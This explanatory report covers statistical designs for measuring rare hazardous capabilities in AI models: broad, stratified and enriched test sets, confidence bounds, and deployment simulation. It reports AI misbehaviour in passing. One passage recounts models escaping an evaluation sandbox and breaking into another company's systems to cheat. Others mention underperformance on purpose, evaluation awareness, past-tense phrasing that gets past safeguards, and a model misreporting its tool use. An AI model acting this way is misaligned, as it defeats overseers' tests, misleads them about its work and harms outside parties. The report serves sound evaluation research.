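# Broad, stratified and enriched test sets for evaluating rare hazardous capabilities in AI models

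## Why rare hazardous capabilities are hard to measure, and three ways to sample for them

A hazardous capability is an AI model's ability to do something that could materially help someone cause severe harm, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. AI developers, government institutes and outside testing firms look for these abilities by giving a model tasks and scoring the results. This works well for abilities that a model shows often, but badly for those that appear on one task in a hundred or one in a thousand. A test set of ordinary size may contain few of the relevant tasks, so a model can pass the test and still have the ability.

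Evaluators can choose tasks in three main ways. A broad sample represents the full range of relevant tasks, a stratified test set samples defined groups of tasks at known rates, and an enriched subset contains only tasks on which hazardous behaviour seems more likely. The choice affects how many tasks the evaluation needs, what it costs and which conclusions it can support.

### Capability and propensity

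Many authors call hazardous capabilities "dangerous capabilities". In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) reserve "severe harm" for "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and test for the abilities that a person misusing a model would need to cause it. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, Carter Musheno argues that the danger also depends on who is using the model and what obstacle they face. A model that explains uranium enrichment is little help to a person without centrifuges, but may be more help to a state that already has the scientists and a civilian nuclear industry.

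Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a stricter philosophical account, in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The condition about trying is useful because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. Requiring reliable success is less suitable because an attacker who can rerun a model a hundred times may need only one success. Evaluators therefore use elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools, repeated attempts and sometimes extra training.

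Propensity is how often a model does something in ordinary use, while capability is whether it can do it at all. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, model the two differently. In their model, more capability never lowers the chance of success on a task, but too much or too little of a propensity such as risk aversion can. To isolate propensity, they wrote tasks so easy that ability would not limit the score, and pushed six families of models toward either extreme. The estimated propensities predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either did alone. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports only a weak correlation across models between general capability and the inclination to act unsafely, so a test of one cannot replace a test of the other.

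A single event can show both a capability and a propensity. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Exploiting a previously unknown software flaw required a capability, while using that capability against an outside company to cheat reflected a propensity.

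### Where the rarity lies

Evaluators count hazardous successes, meaning scored results in which the model completes a step that would materially help cause harm. A low count can have different causes, and a remedy for one does not fix another.

The capability may matter on only a few tasks. Most of what people ask a general-purpose model to do has no bearing on weapons or intrusion, and even specialised test sets include irrelevant tasks. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of CSAW, a hacking competition whose challenges several research groups have used to test models. Some of those challenges require general computer science, such as searching a maze, and success on them reveals little about a model's ability to carry out an attack. In this case the evaluator needs more tasks that require the capability, because repeating the same tasks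 does not help.

A capability can also be rare because the model is unlikely to succeed on any single attempt. A model with a 2% chance of solving a task on each try has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent tries. An average score does not distinguish a model that always solves a few tasks from one that occasionally solves all of them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, an announcement from the US standards agency NIST, gives a harmless example in which a group of models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set about logical fallacies. Results on the table questions varied mainly from one question to another and were fairly consistent when the same question was repeated, while results on the fallacy questions were less consistent across repeats.

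Rarity can also depend on the people and settings around the model. Bengio and colleagues note that putting a harmful request into the past tense can get it past a model's safety training, and that safeguards sometimes fail in languages uncommon in the training data. Few users will find such a phrasing, but those who do may be the ones evaluators should worry about. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice requires AI developers to examine a model's propensities and its affordances (roughly, what its setting lets it do) as well as its capabilities. Behaviour may also depend on the test itself, because a model may recognise that it is being tested, which evaluators call evaluation awareness. In experiments, some models have performed below their ability.

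*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. Some evaluators try to reduce that bias by testing versions of a model without refusal training, adding tools or slightly modifying the model's weights. Better sampling of tasks cannot replace these steps, because a model that performs below its ability will also do so on well-chosen tasks.

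### Four questions an evaluation may have to answer

The simplest question is whether the model has the capability at all. One verified success is enough to show that it does, but repeated failures don't show that it doesn't. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) quantifies this asymmetry. If a procedure produces a false positive with probability ε, one reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 1/ε, or by 100 when ε is 1%. When successes are rare, failing to find one barely changes those odds. This is a problem for developers, who, according to Shah and colleagues, typically use such evaluations to argue that a model lacks the capability and so needs no special safeguards.

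A second question is how often hazardous success occurs over a stated task population, the full set of tasks the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the latter are more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a selection of those questions. In NIST's comparison of 22 models, some pairs may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. An evaluator who doesn't specify the population can't tell which claim the data support.

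Decisions about releasing a model often depend on whether it exceeds an earlier model or a threshold fixed in advance. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how companies check whether a new model scores consistently below one they have already judged safe enough to release. Thresholds also need to be justified. In a worked example, Gekker and colleagues set one at a model succeeding 10% of the time at writing code that spreads through a network and does damage. They add that whether success on 5% of tasks makes a model dangerous depends on the threat being considered. Several companies attach safeguards to such thresholds in their published frameworks.

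An uplift trial tests whether a model helps people by randomly giving some participants access to it and comparing their results with those of the others. The result can differ from what the model's own scores suggest. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, with 153 participants, that found no significant effect on completing a multistage procedure.

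The question an evaluation is meant to answer determines which statistics to compute as well as what to sample. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. It also warns that counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds measures something different from averaging over the attempts.

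### A running example

This example uses invented figures to keep the arithmetic simple. In a large population of tasks, 2% are hazard-prone, and each model makes one scored attempt at each task it receives.

| Tasks | Share of population | Older model: hazardous success | Newer model: hazardous success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-prone | 2% | 15% | 30% |
| All others | 98% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Whole population | 100% | 0.40% | 0.70% |

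The bottom row is a weighted average, which for the newer model is 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.70%. The newer model succeeds twice as often as the older one on the hazard-prone tasks, a gap of 15 percentage points, but over the whole population the gap is only 0.3 points.

### What a sample can establish

An evaluation is an experiment, as *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results, puts it, and its score is a noisy estimate of an underlying quantity. The standard error measures the noise: it is the typical distance between the observed share of successes and the true one. If an evaluator draws n tasks at random and the model succeeds on a share p of them, the standard error is

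√(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose the newer model attempts 1,000 random tasks and succeeds on seven, about the expected number. The estimated success rate is 0.70%, with a standard error of 0.26 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook formula is the estimate plus and minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.18% to 1.22%. For rare events, the relative error (the standard error divided by the estimate) is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of successes. With seven successes it is about 38%, regardless of the number of failures. The evaluator needs four times as many tasks to halve the relative error.

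The textbook method also assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that intervals built on this assumption miss the true value more often than they should when the test set is small, and offers better ones. When events are rare, larger test sets have the same problem because they still contain few successes. For seven successes in 1,000, an exact binomial calculation gives an interval of about 0.28% to 1.44%, which is noticeably higher at both ends than the textbook interval.

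With no successes, this method fails because the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. The usual substitute is the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the probability of n independent failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a value of p close to 3/n, which serves as a 95% upper bound. After 300 trials with no successes, the bound is 1%. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the exact number of trials, log(0.05)/log(1 − p) rounded up, which is 299 for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%.

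Medicine has long used this reasoning for complications that have not yet occurred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic discussion in 1983, which stressed that observing zero events does not show that the risk is zero.

In the running example, the newer model has about a 12% chance of having no successes on 300 random tasks. An evaluator who saw that result would correctly report that the overall success rate was probably below 1%. But the sample would have contained only about six hazard-prone tasks, and since such tasks make up 2% of the population, an overall rate of 1% is compatible with success on up to half of them. A reader who applied the 1% bound to the hazard-prone tasks alone would reach a false clearance, meaning a conclusion that a model lacks a hazardous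 capability that it has.

The formulas also assume independent trials. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks give 300 results, but these carry less information about the task population than one attempt at each of 300 tasks. Near-copies of a single prompt cause the same problem. *evalci* cites Miller (2024) for standard errors that account for such related results.

Comparing two models can also produce false alarms and misses. A false alarm occurs when the evaluation indicates a difference that does not exist, and evaluators conventionally set its probability at 5%. The risk grows with the number of comparisons. The *evalci* paper finds that in one public ranking of models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring places were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Power is the probability that the evaluation detects a difference of a stated size if it exists,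 rather than missing it. If each model in the running example attempts 1,000 random tasks, the newer model is expected to succeed seven times and the older one four times. A standard two-sided test then has a power of only about 15%, so the evaluation would fail to show that the newer model was more hazardous roughly six times in seven.

The two errors are rarely equally harmful. Gekker and colleagues weigh the danger of missing a critical capability against the harm from needless restrictions, including a loss of trust in the evaluation when a real risk emerges. Similarly, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that a probability estimate that is too low hides real failures, while one that is too high misdirects auditing effort. The conventional 5% limit applies only to false alarms, so an evaluator who worries more about missing a capability also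 has to set the test's power before running it.

Kaur instead measures how much a clean result should change a belief about the harm rate. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the odds that the harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% are multiplied by only 0.77. When the rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean prompts are enough to cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of ten. A more discriminating test can provide the same evidence with fewer runs. Kaur calculates that if a procedure draws harm from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time, a single clean run provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts do when comparing rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A clean run provides no evidence if the procedure is equally likely to draw harm from either model.

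### The three designs

A broad sample gives hazard-prone tasks no extra weight. An evaluator might draw 1,000 requests at random from a coding assistant's logs and test the model on them. In the running example, about 20 of these would be hazard-prone. The resulting rate directly estimates the rate across all requests, and the evaluator doesn't need to know beforehand where the hazard lies. However, 98% of the effort goes into tasks where the hazard almost never appears.

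Both of the other designs require the evaluator to label tasks before seeing the tested model's results. The evaluator labels them using a marker, which can be a feature, a score or an expert judgement. Tasks that the marker labels hazard-prone are marker-positive, and the rest are marker-negative. Prevalence is the share of tasks in the population that are truly hazard-prone, here 2%. Real markers mislabel some tasks, but the figures below assume a perfect one.

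In a stratified test set, the evaluator draws separately from each group, or stratum, and records the sampling rates. For example, the evaluator could sort the same logs into requests that involve finding or exploiting software flaws and all other requests, then take 500 tasks from each group. The newer model would succeed on about 150 tasks from the first group and perhaps one or none from the second. Its raw success rate, around 15%, would not match the rate in any real population. Weighting the two results by the groups' shares of the logs, 2% and 98%, brings the estimate back to about 0.70%. The evaluator can also estimate the rate on hazard-prone tasks from 500 of them instead of 20.

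An enriched subset drops the second pile, so all 1,000 tasks involve software flaws. The expected counts are 300 successes for the newer model and 150 for the older, a difference that any reasonable statistical test would detect. But the subset doesn't measure success on marker-negative tasks, which in the running example account for about one in seven of the newer model's hazardous successes over the whole population and about a quarter of the older model's. To convert the newer model's 30% success rate on the subset into a population rate, the evaluator also needs a trustworthy estimate of prevalence and some evidence about the marker-negative tasks.

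Broad and stratified sampling come from official statistics. In 1895 Anders Kiær, the head of Norway's statistical office, argued that a well-made sample could replace a full national count. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman gave random sampling within strata a mathematical basis, including a rule, now called Neyman allocation, for dividing a sample among the strata. Enrichment owes more to clinical trials, where researchers sometimes enrol only patients whose biological markers suggest that a drug will work for them, as in the trials of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab. Calculating power in advance also comes largely from medicine. Kaur traces it to early drug approvals based on the assumption that a lack of adverse events in small trials proved a drug safe, and to the failures that followed, including thalidomide.

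## What a broad, representative sample can show

A broad sample is the natural design for measuring how often hazardous successes occur across a population of tasks. It can settle whether a model has a capability only if the sample includes a success. An evaluator can also use it to compare a model with an earlier one, which takes more tasks than estimating one model's rate, or with a threshold, if the threshold is a rate over the same population. It cannot show how much a model helps people, because that requires an uplift trial.

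### Drawing the sample

The evaluator first has to define the population and find a list or log that covers it. For models in public use, the obvious source is the record of what users have asked. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses such records in a method called deployment simulation. OpenAI draws user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, keeps each conversation up to that message, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader labels the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast of the rate after release.

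Even a very large log covers only part of a model's use. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, but excluded users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve models, temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and requests sent through the API or the coding tool Codex. These omissions may matter more for hazardous capabilities than for everyday misbehaviour, because someone planning an attack has reasons to prefer temporary chats or automated access.

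Drawing messages at random gives a conversation with ten user messages ten times the weight of a conversation with one. This weighting is correct for estimating a rate per message but not a rate per user.

Logs also contain many near-copies. WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, includes large families of almost identical automated prompts, for example from image-generation bots. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of how well explanations of model behaviour hold up, uses WildChat but keeps at most five prompts from each group that shares the same first 100 characters. This makes the set more varied but changes the population it represents. If automated prompts make up a tenth of real traffic, they should make up a tenth of a broad sample, and the evaluator should allow for the repetition when calculating the error.

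A longer window of traffic covers more kinds of use, while a shorter one is closer to the traffic the new model will receive. Williams and colleagues chose long windows, but later found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models. They concluded that recent traffic might have been the better choice.

Publicly available safety benchmarks are a poor substitute for a sample of real use. Kaur compared two well-known collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. A model can pass such a benchmark and still often cause harm in use, if the harm arises on requests the benchmark rarely contains. A clean result puts no limit on the rate of harm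 in use unless the evaluator can justify an assumption linking the benchmark's requests to real ones. The comparison covers only ordinary queries, so the benchmarks may still resemble what attackers send.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose that an evaluator wants to tell an unacceptable harm rate, p, from an acceptable one, rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The probability that n independent prompts all produce harmless output is (1 − p)ⁿ at the unacceptable rate and (1 − rp)ⁿ at the acceptable one. Dividing the first by the second gives Kaur's likelihood ratio for a result with no harms:

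Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ.

The evaluator multiplies the prior odds of the unacceptable rate by Λ, so a value near 1 barely changes them and a value near 0 is strong reassurance. With r at one half and the 520 prompts of AdvBench, Λ is 0.07 when p is 1%, so a clean result divides the odds by about 14. When p is 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, as mentioned earlier.

To plan a test, the evaluator decides how small Λ must be, calls that value τ, and solves for n:

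n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)].

A harm that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as many prompts. The table uses r = ½ throughout.

| Harm rate, p | Chance that 520 prompts are all clean | Factor by which that result multiplies the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 0.97 | 46,049 |
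| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.997 | 460,514 |

If the evaluator treats a clean result as proof of safety, the second column gives the probability of a false clearance. Reporting an upper limit instead is a weaker but sound claim. If all 520 prompts give clean results, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 0.57% for the population that the prompts represent.

The right value of τ depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one needlessly. If it is L times as bad, Kaur shows that a developer should release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1/L. Starting from even odds, an L of 100 therefore requires a τ of 0.01, which takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

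The same formula gives the lowest harm rate at which a clean result can be reassuring. If the evaluator can run at most N independent prompts, the boundary is

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)].

For 100,000 prompts and a τ of one half, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that rate, 100,000 clean results would reduce the odds by less than half. For a tenfold reduction, the boundary rises to about 4.6 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any category of weapons-related harm falls below the boundary, because the rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured. If a developer suspects that one does, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence rather than a bigger benchmark.

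The boundary applies to whatever the grader counts as harm. A stricter grader that also flags borderline answers will record more events, which can move a category above the boundary. The evaluator then has a more reliable estimate, but it includes borderline answers as well as clearly harmful ones.

A single harmful output can show that a model has a capability while also being evidence that it produces such outputs at a lower rate. If one of 520 prompts produces a harmful answer, the model can clearly produce one. But at a rate of 1% the evaluator would expect about five, so seeing only one cuts the odds of a 1% rate relative to a 0.5% rate roughly sevenfold.

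Prompts written as variants of a few templates are not independent. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between results for prompts from the same template. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

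Results are also hard to interpret when the unit of measurement is unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The company sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many of these met that description. A reader can calculate the rate per prompt, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the rate per response, which is what users experience.

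### Why a high success rate is not enough

A broad sample is a passive test in which the evaluator waits for harm to appear at its natural rate, whereas red-teamers search for it. To cover both kinds of test, Kaur replaces the two harm rates with two elicitation rates: q₁, the probability that a procedure elicits harm from a model of elevated risk, and q₀, the probability that it elicits harm from an acceptable model. The likelihood ratio after n failed attempts becomes [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

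If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, as assumed earlier, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the tested model is unsafe ninefold. If a second kind of campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but also against 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns cut those odds less than eightfold. Published results often give only the success rate against the tested model, so readers cannot tell whether the procedure can distinguish an unsafe model from an acceptable one.

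The rates in this example are illustrative. To measure q₁, the evaluator needs a positive control, meaning a reference model known to have the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone accepts as safe. The evaluator must also count each campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because the attacker chooses each prompt based on the last answer.

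This reasoning applies to choosing tasks as well as attacks. Tasks on which every model succeeds add little evidence, even when their subject is alarming.

### Representative prompts against difficult ones

Williams and colleagues provide the best direct comparison of a broad sample with a deliberately difficult one, because they checked both against how models behaved after release. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from disallowed sexual content to lying about the use of tools. They also made similar forecasts in retrospect for earlier models. The difficult set, which OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts, covers only disallowed content and consists of real user prompts that had previously led models to misbehave.

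When the rate of disallowed content in a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). The sample is small, even pooled over three launches, and the whole difference comes from five cases. Three of the five concern extremist content, where no model failed on any of the difficult prompts, so those prompts could not show a change. Across all 27 changes, including smaller ones, deployment simulation was correct in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

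A model's failure rate can also rise on difficult prompts collected by its developer while falling in real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate of such failures in real use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies.

The broad sample also gave usable estimates of the rates themselves. Across 60 combinations of category and launch, predicted and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A companion article, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

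Other results count against the method. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would predict rates better than assuming no change from the previous model, but for GPT-5.4 it did not (p = 0.66). Nine of the 20 rates had changed by a factor of less than 1.5 since GPT-5.2, and a forecast of no change is hard to beat for such categories. Simulation was closer for eight of the other 11 categories, but a developer does not know beforehand which rates will change that much.

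Simulation estimated rates more accurately than difficult prompts did in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes, and they caution against treating the result as confirmatory. After GPT-5.4's release, they also improved the simulation and made new forecasts, which they finalized before looking at the outcomes.

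The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming the previous model's rate would have given 11. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the live service. When Williams and colleagues kept the simulated environment fixed and changed only the source of the prompts, the largest error was about 2.5-fold. A test can therefore be unrepresentative even with representative prompts, if the model's tools and settings differ from those in real use.

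Simulation might still have revealed this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. An automated search of simulated replies, run in retrospect, would have found it. That is one success on a fairly common fault, so it is weak evidence of how well the search would find rare ones.

OpenAI has since applied the method to its own employees' coding work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which the new model received 34 flags for serious misaligned behaviour (0.063%), compared with 73 (0.135%) for its predecessor. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about internal use only. The new model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks.

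### The detection floor

Williams and colleagues estimated that the lowest rate at which they could expect to discover a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000. They assumed that their automated search would always find a behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. To keep the total chance of missing any of them to 5%, they allowed each at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, a behaviour meets that condition if its true rate is at least 0.00286%, or 20 expected cases.

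The floor can also be defined in other ways. By the rule of three, the same 700,000 conversations would have at least a 95% chance of containing one or more cases of any behaviour that occurs in more than about 0.0004% of conversations. One case is enough if a grader is already looking for that behaviour, but an open-ended search may overlook it. OpenAI says its approach cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

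These floors are low for a test, but failures below them can still occur often in mass use. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a study of methods for finding rare model behaviour, points out that a released model receives more requests, and more varied ones, than it did in testing. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but it would occur about ten times a day in a service that handles 100 million conversations daily.

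### Repeating the exercise with public conversations

Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with roughly 100,000 WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies, graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and compared the rates with those in OpenAI's own traffic.

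The public sample gave rough but useful predictions. Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.65, and 95% of predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. In the related test by Williams and colleagues, which covered three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would misbehave more often in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

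It did much worse where use has changed most. For six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Even a very large random sample can represent the wrong population, and in this one about two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% contained only a greeting.

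Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often a grader found anything wrong with their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke high-stakes misbehaviour, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This may be because ordinary conversations reveal something about severe risks, but they note that common faults, such as invented facts or poor judgement about when to refuse, may also drive Petri's overall score. In that case, the agreement would be little evidence about rare and severe behaviour. They leave open which explanation is right.

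### Two numbers for the same fault

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that about 18% of GPT-5.5's replies to difficult prompts concerning harassment violated OpenAI's policy. That is more than 300 times the rate of about 0.056% that OpenAI estimated for a sample representative of recent use.

Both figures are correct. The 18% applies to prompts that OpenAI chose because earlier models had handled them badly, and the company says error rates on this set do not represent average traffic. The set is useful for checking whether a known weakness has improved. The 0.056% is how often the model would produce such replies across ordinary use, before other safeguards act. Quoting the 18% as the rate in ordinary use would greatly exaggerate the problem. The 0.056% would hide the problem if it were taken as the chance of failure on a provocative request.

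The smaller number is also less certain. OpenAI called its method experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company has changed the simulation too much to fairly check the GPT-5.5 estimates against later use. The comparison is firmer for the preceding model, GPT-5.4. It failed on 21% of the difficult harassment prompts, and Williams and colleagues measured a rate of 0.063% in its actual use.

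Difficult sets have their own measurement problems. GPT-5.5's share of acceptable replies on hateful content appeared to drop from 94% to 87%. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate text containing such content, and its policy allows translating it.

### What follows for capability

All these deployment studies measure propensity, which is how often a model does things like lie about its tools or write abusive text when ordinary users make ordinary requests. They don't measure whether it could design a pathogen if someone tried hard to make it. Sheahan and Carroll included a category for biological risk, but its rate depends on how often users raise the subject and how often the model complies. A rate near zero could mean that the model lacks the ability, that it refuses, or that almost nobody asked.

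Past requests are a worse guide to a model's risks when the model has a new capability. Users do not ask an old model for things they know it cannot do, so its logs may contain few of the tasks on which a stronger model would be dangerous. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that old conversations may fail to reveal risks from new abilities, and that reweighting them would not fix this.

An evaluator could instead draw a broad sample of capability tasks, such as the steps of many different attacks, and use full elicitation on each. The arithmetic of clean results would then apply to capability as well, but such a sample is hard to collect and to run. Capability tasks have no naturally occurring log to sample from, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real adversarial requests. Running and grading enough tasks also takes time and money. In the running example, a broad sample of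 100,000 tasks would yield about 700 hazardous successes by the newer model and a relative error of only 4%. A sample that large is practical when each task is a chat reply that an AI grader can score in seconds, but not when each task takes a model hours or needs a virologist to judge.

Comparing the two approaches, OpenAI likewise rates traditional targeted tests as better for rare but severe risks, and says that adversarial evaluations, red-teaming and targeted analysis of extreme risks "remain necessary". When failures on a given request are rare, researchers can use importance sampling, which needed only 5% of the usual number of samples in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). When the kind of request is itself rare, Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling that favours conversations in which misbehaviour is likely.

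## Building and weighting a stratified test set

The precision of a stratified test set depends on how the evaluator defines the strata, measures their shares of the population and divides the tests among them.

### The procedure

The evaluator first uses a marker to divide the task population into strata. Every task must belong to exactly one stratum, and the division must be final before anyone sees the tested model's results. Otherwise, an evaluator could raise the hazard-prone stratum's success rate just by moving tasks the model had solved into it.

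The evaluator next needs to find each stratum's share of the population. If the evaluator can apply the marker to every task in a log, the shares are known exactly. Otherwise the evaluator can label a random sample of tasks, which takes little compute because the model doesn't have to attempt them. An error in a share causes an error in the overall rate. In the running example, if hazard-prone tasks made up 3% of the population instead of 2%, the newer model's overall rate would be 1.00% instead of 0.70%. Estimating the share from 2,000 random tasks would add a standard error of about 0.09 percentage points to the overall rate. Labelling 10,000 would reduce that to about 0.04.

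The evaluator then decides how many tasks to test in each stratum, draws them at random from that stratum, and runs the tests. Elicitation and grading should be the same in every stratum, because otherwise the total combines measurements of different things. To calculate the total, the evaluator weights each stratum's rate by its share of the population, and then reports the separate rates as well as the total.

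### The weighted estimate and its error

Let W_h be the share of stratum h, n_h the number of tasks tested in it, and p̂_h the observed success rate. The estimate of the overall rate is

p̂ = Σ W_h p̂_h.

If p_h is the true rate in the stratum, the variance of this estimate (the square of its standard error) is

Var(p̂) = Σ W_h² p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h.

In the earlier example with 500 tasks per stratum, 150 successes on hazard-prone tasks and one on an ordinary task give an estimate of about 0.80%. Without the success on the ordinary task, the estimate would be 0.60%. Each ordinary task represents far more of the population, so one success there raises the estimate as much as 49 successes on hazard-prone tasks.

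The variance formula assumes that the population is much larger than the sample. When the evaluator draws from a fixed pool without repeats, each stratum's term is multiplied by 1 − n_h/N_h, where N_h is the number of tasks in the stratum. This correction can matter for hazardous tasks because experts may have written only a few hundred. Testing 228 tasks from a pool of 300 roughly halves the standard error of the stratum's rate compared with drawing them from a very large pool. But the smaller error applies only to that pool and doesn't measure how well its 300 tasks represent other hazardous tasks.

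Stratification also works with a mediocre marker. If the marker misses a quarter of the hazard-prone tasks, they end up in the ordinary stratum, where some of them are still sampled. The weighted estimate remains correct on average, but it is less precise. With the best division of 1,000 tests between the strata, its standard error rises from 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points. An enriched subset would leave those tasks out.

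### Dividing the tests among the strata

Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the tests as it has of the population. Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number. Neyman allocation minimises the variance of the overall estimate for a fixed number of tests n, by setting

n_h = n × W_h σ_h / Σ W_g σ_g,

where the sum runs over all the strata and σ_h is the standard deviation within the stratum. For a task scored as success or failure, σ_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)), which is largest at a success rate of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. A stratum therefore gets more tests if it is large or if its results are hard to predict.

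The table shows what 1,000 tests of the newer model achieve under each rule. The last column gives the number of tasks that a simple random sample would need to estimate the overall rate equally well.

| Design | Hazard-prone tasks | Other tasks | Standard error, overall rate | Standard error, hazard-prone rate | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 20 | about 980 | 0.26 points | about 10 points | 1,000 |
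| Proportional | 20 | 980 | 0.23 points | 10 points | 1,340 |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 0.14 points | 2 points | 3,320 |
| Neyman | 228 | 772 | 0.13 points | 3 points | 4,300 |

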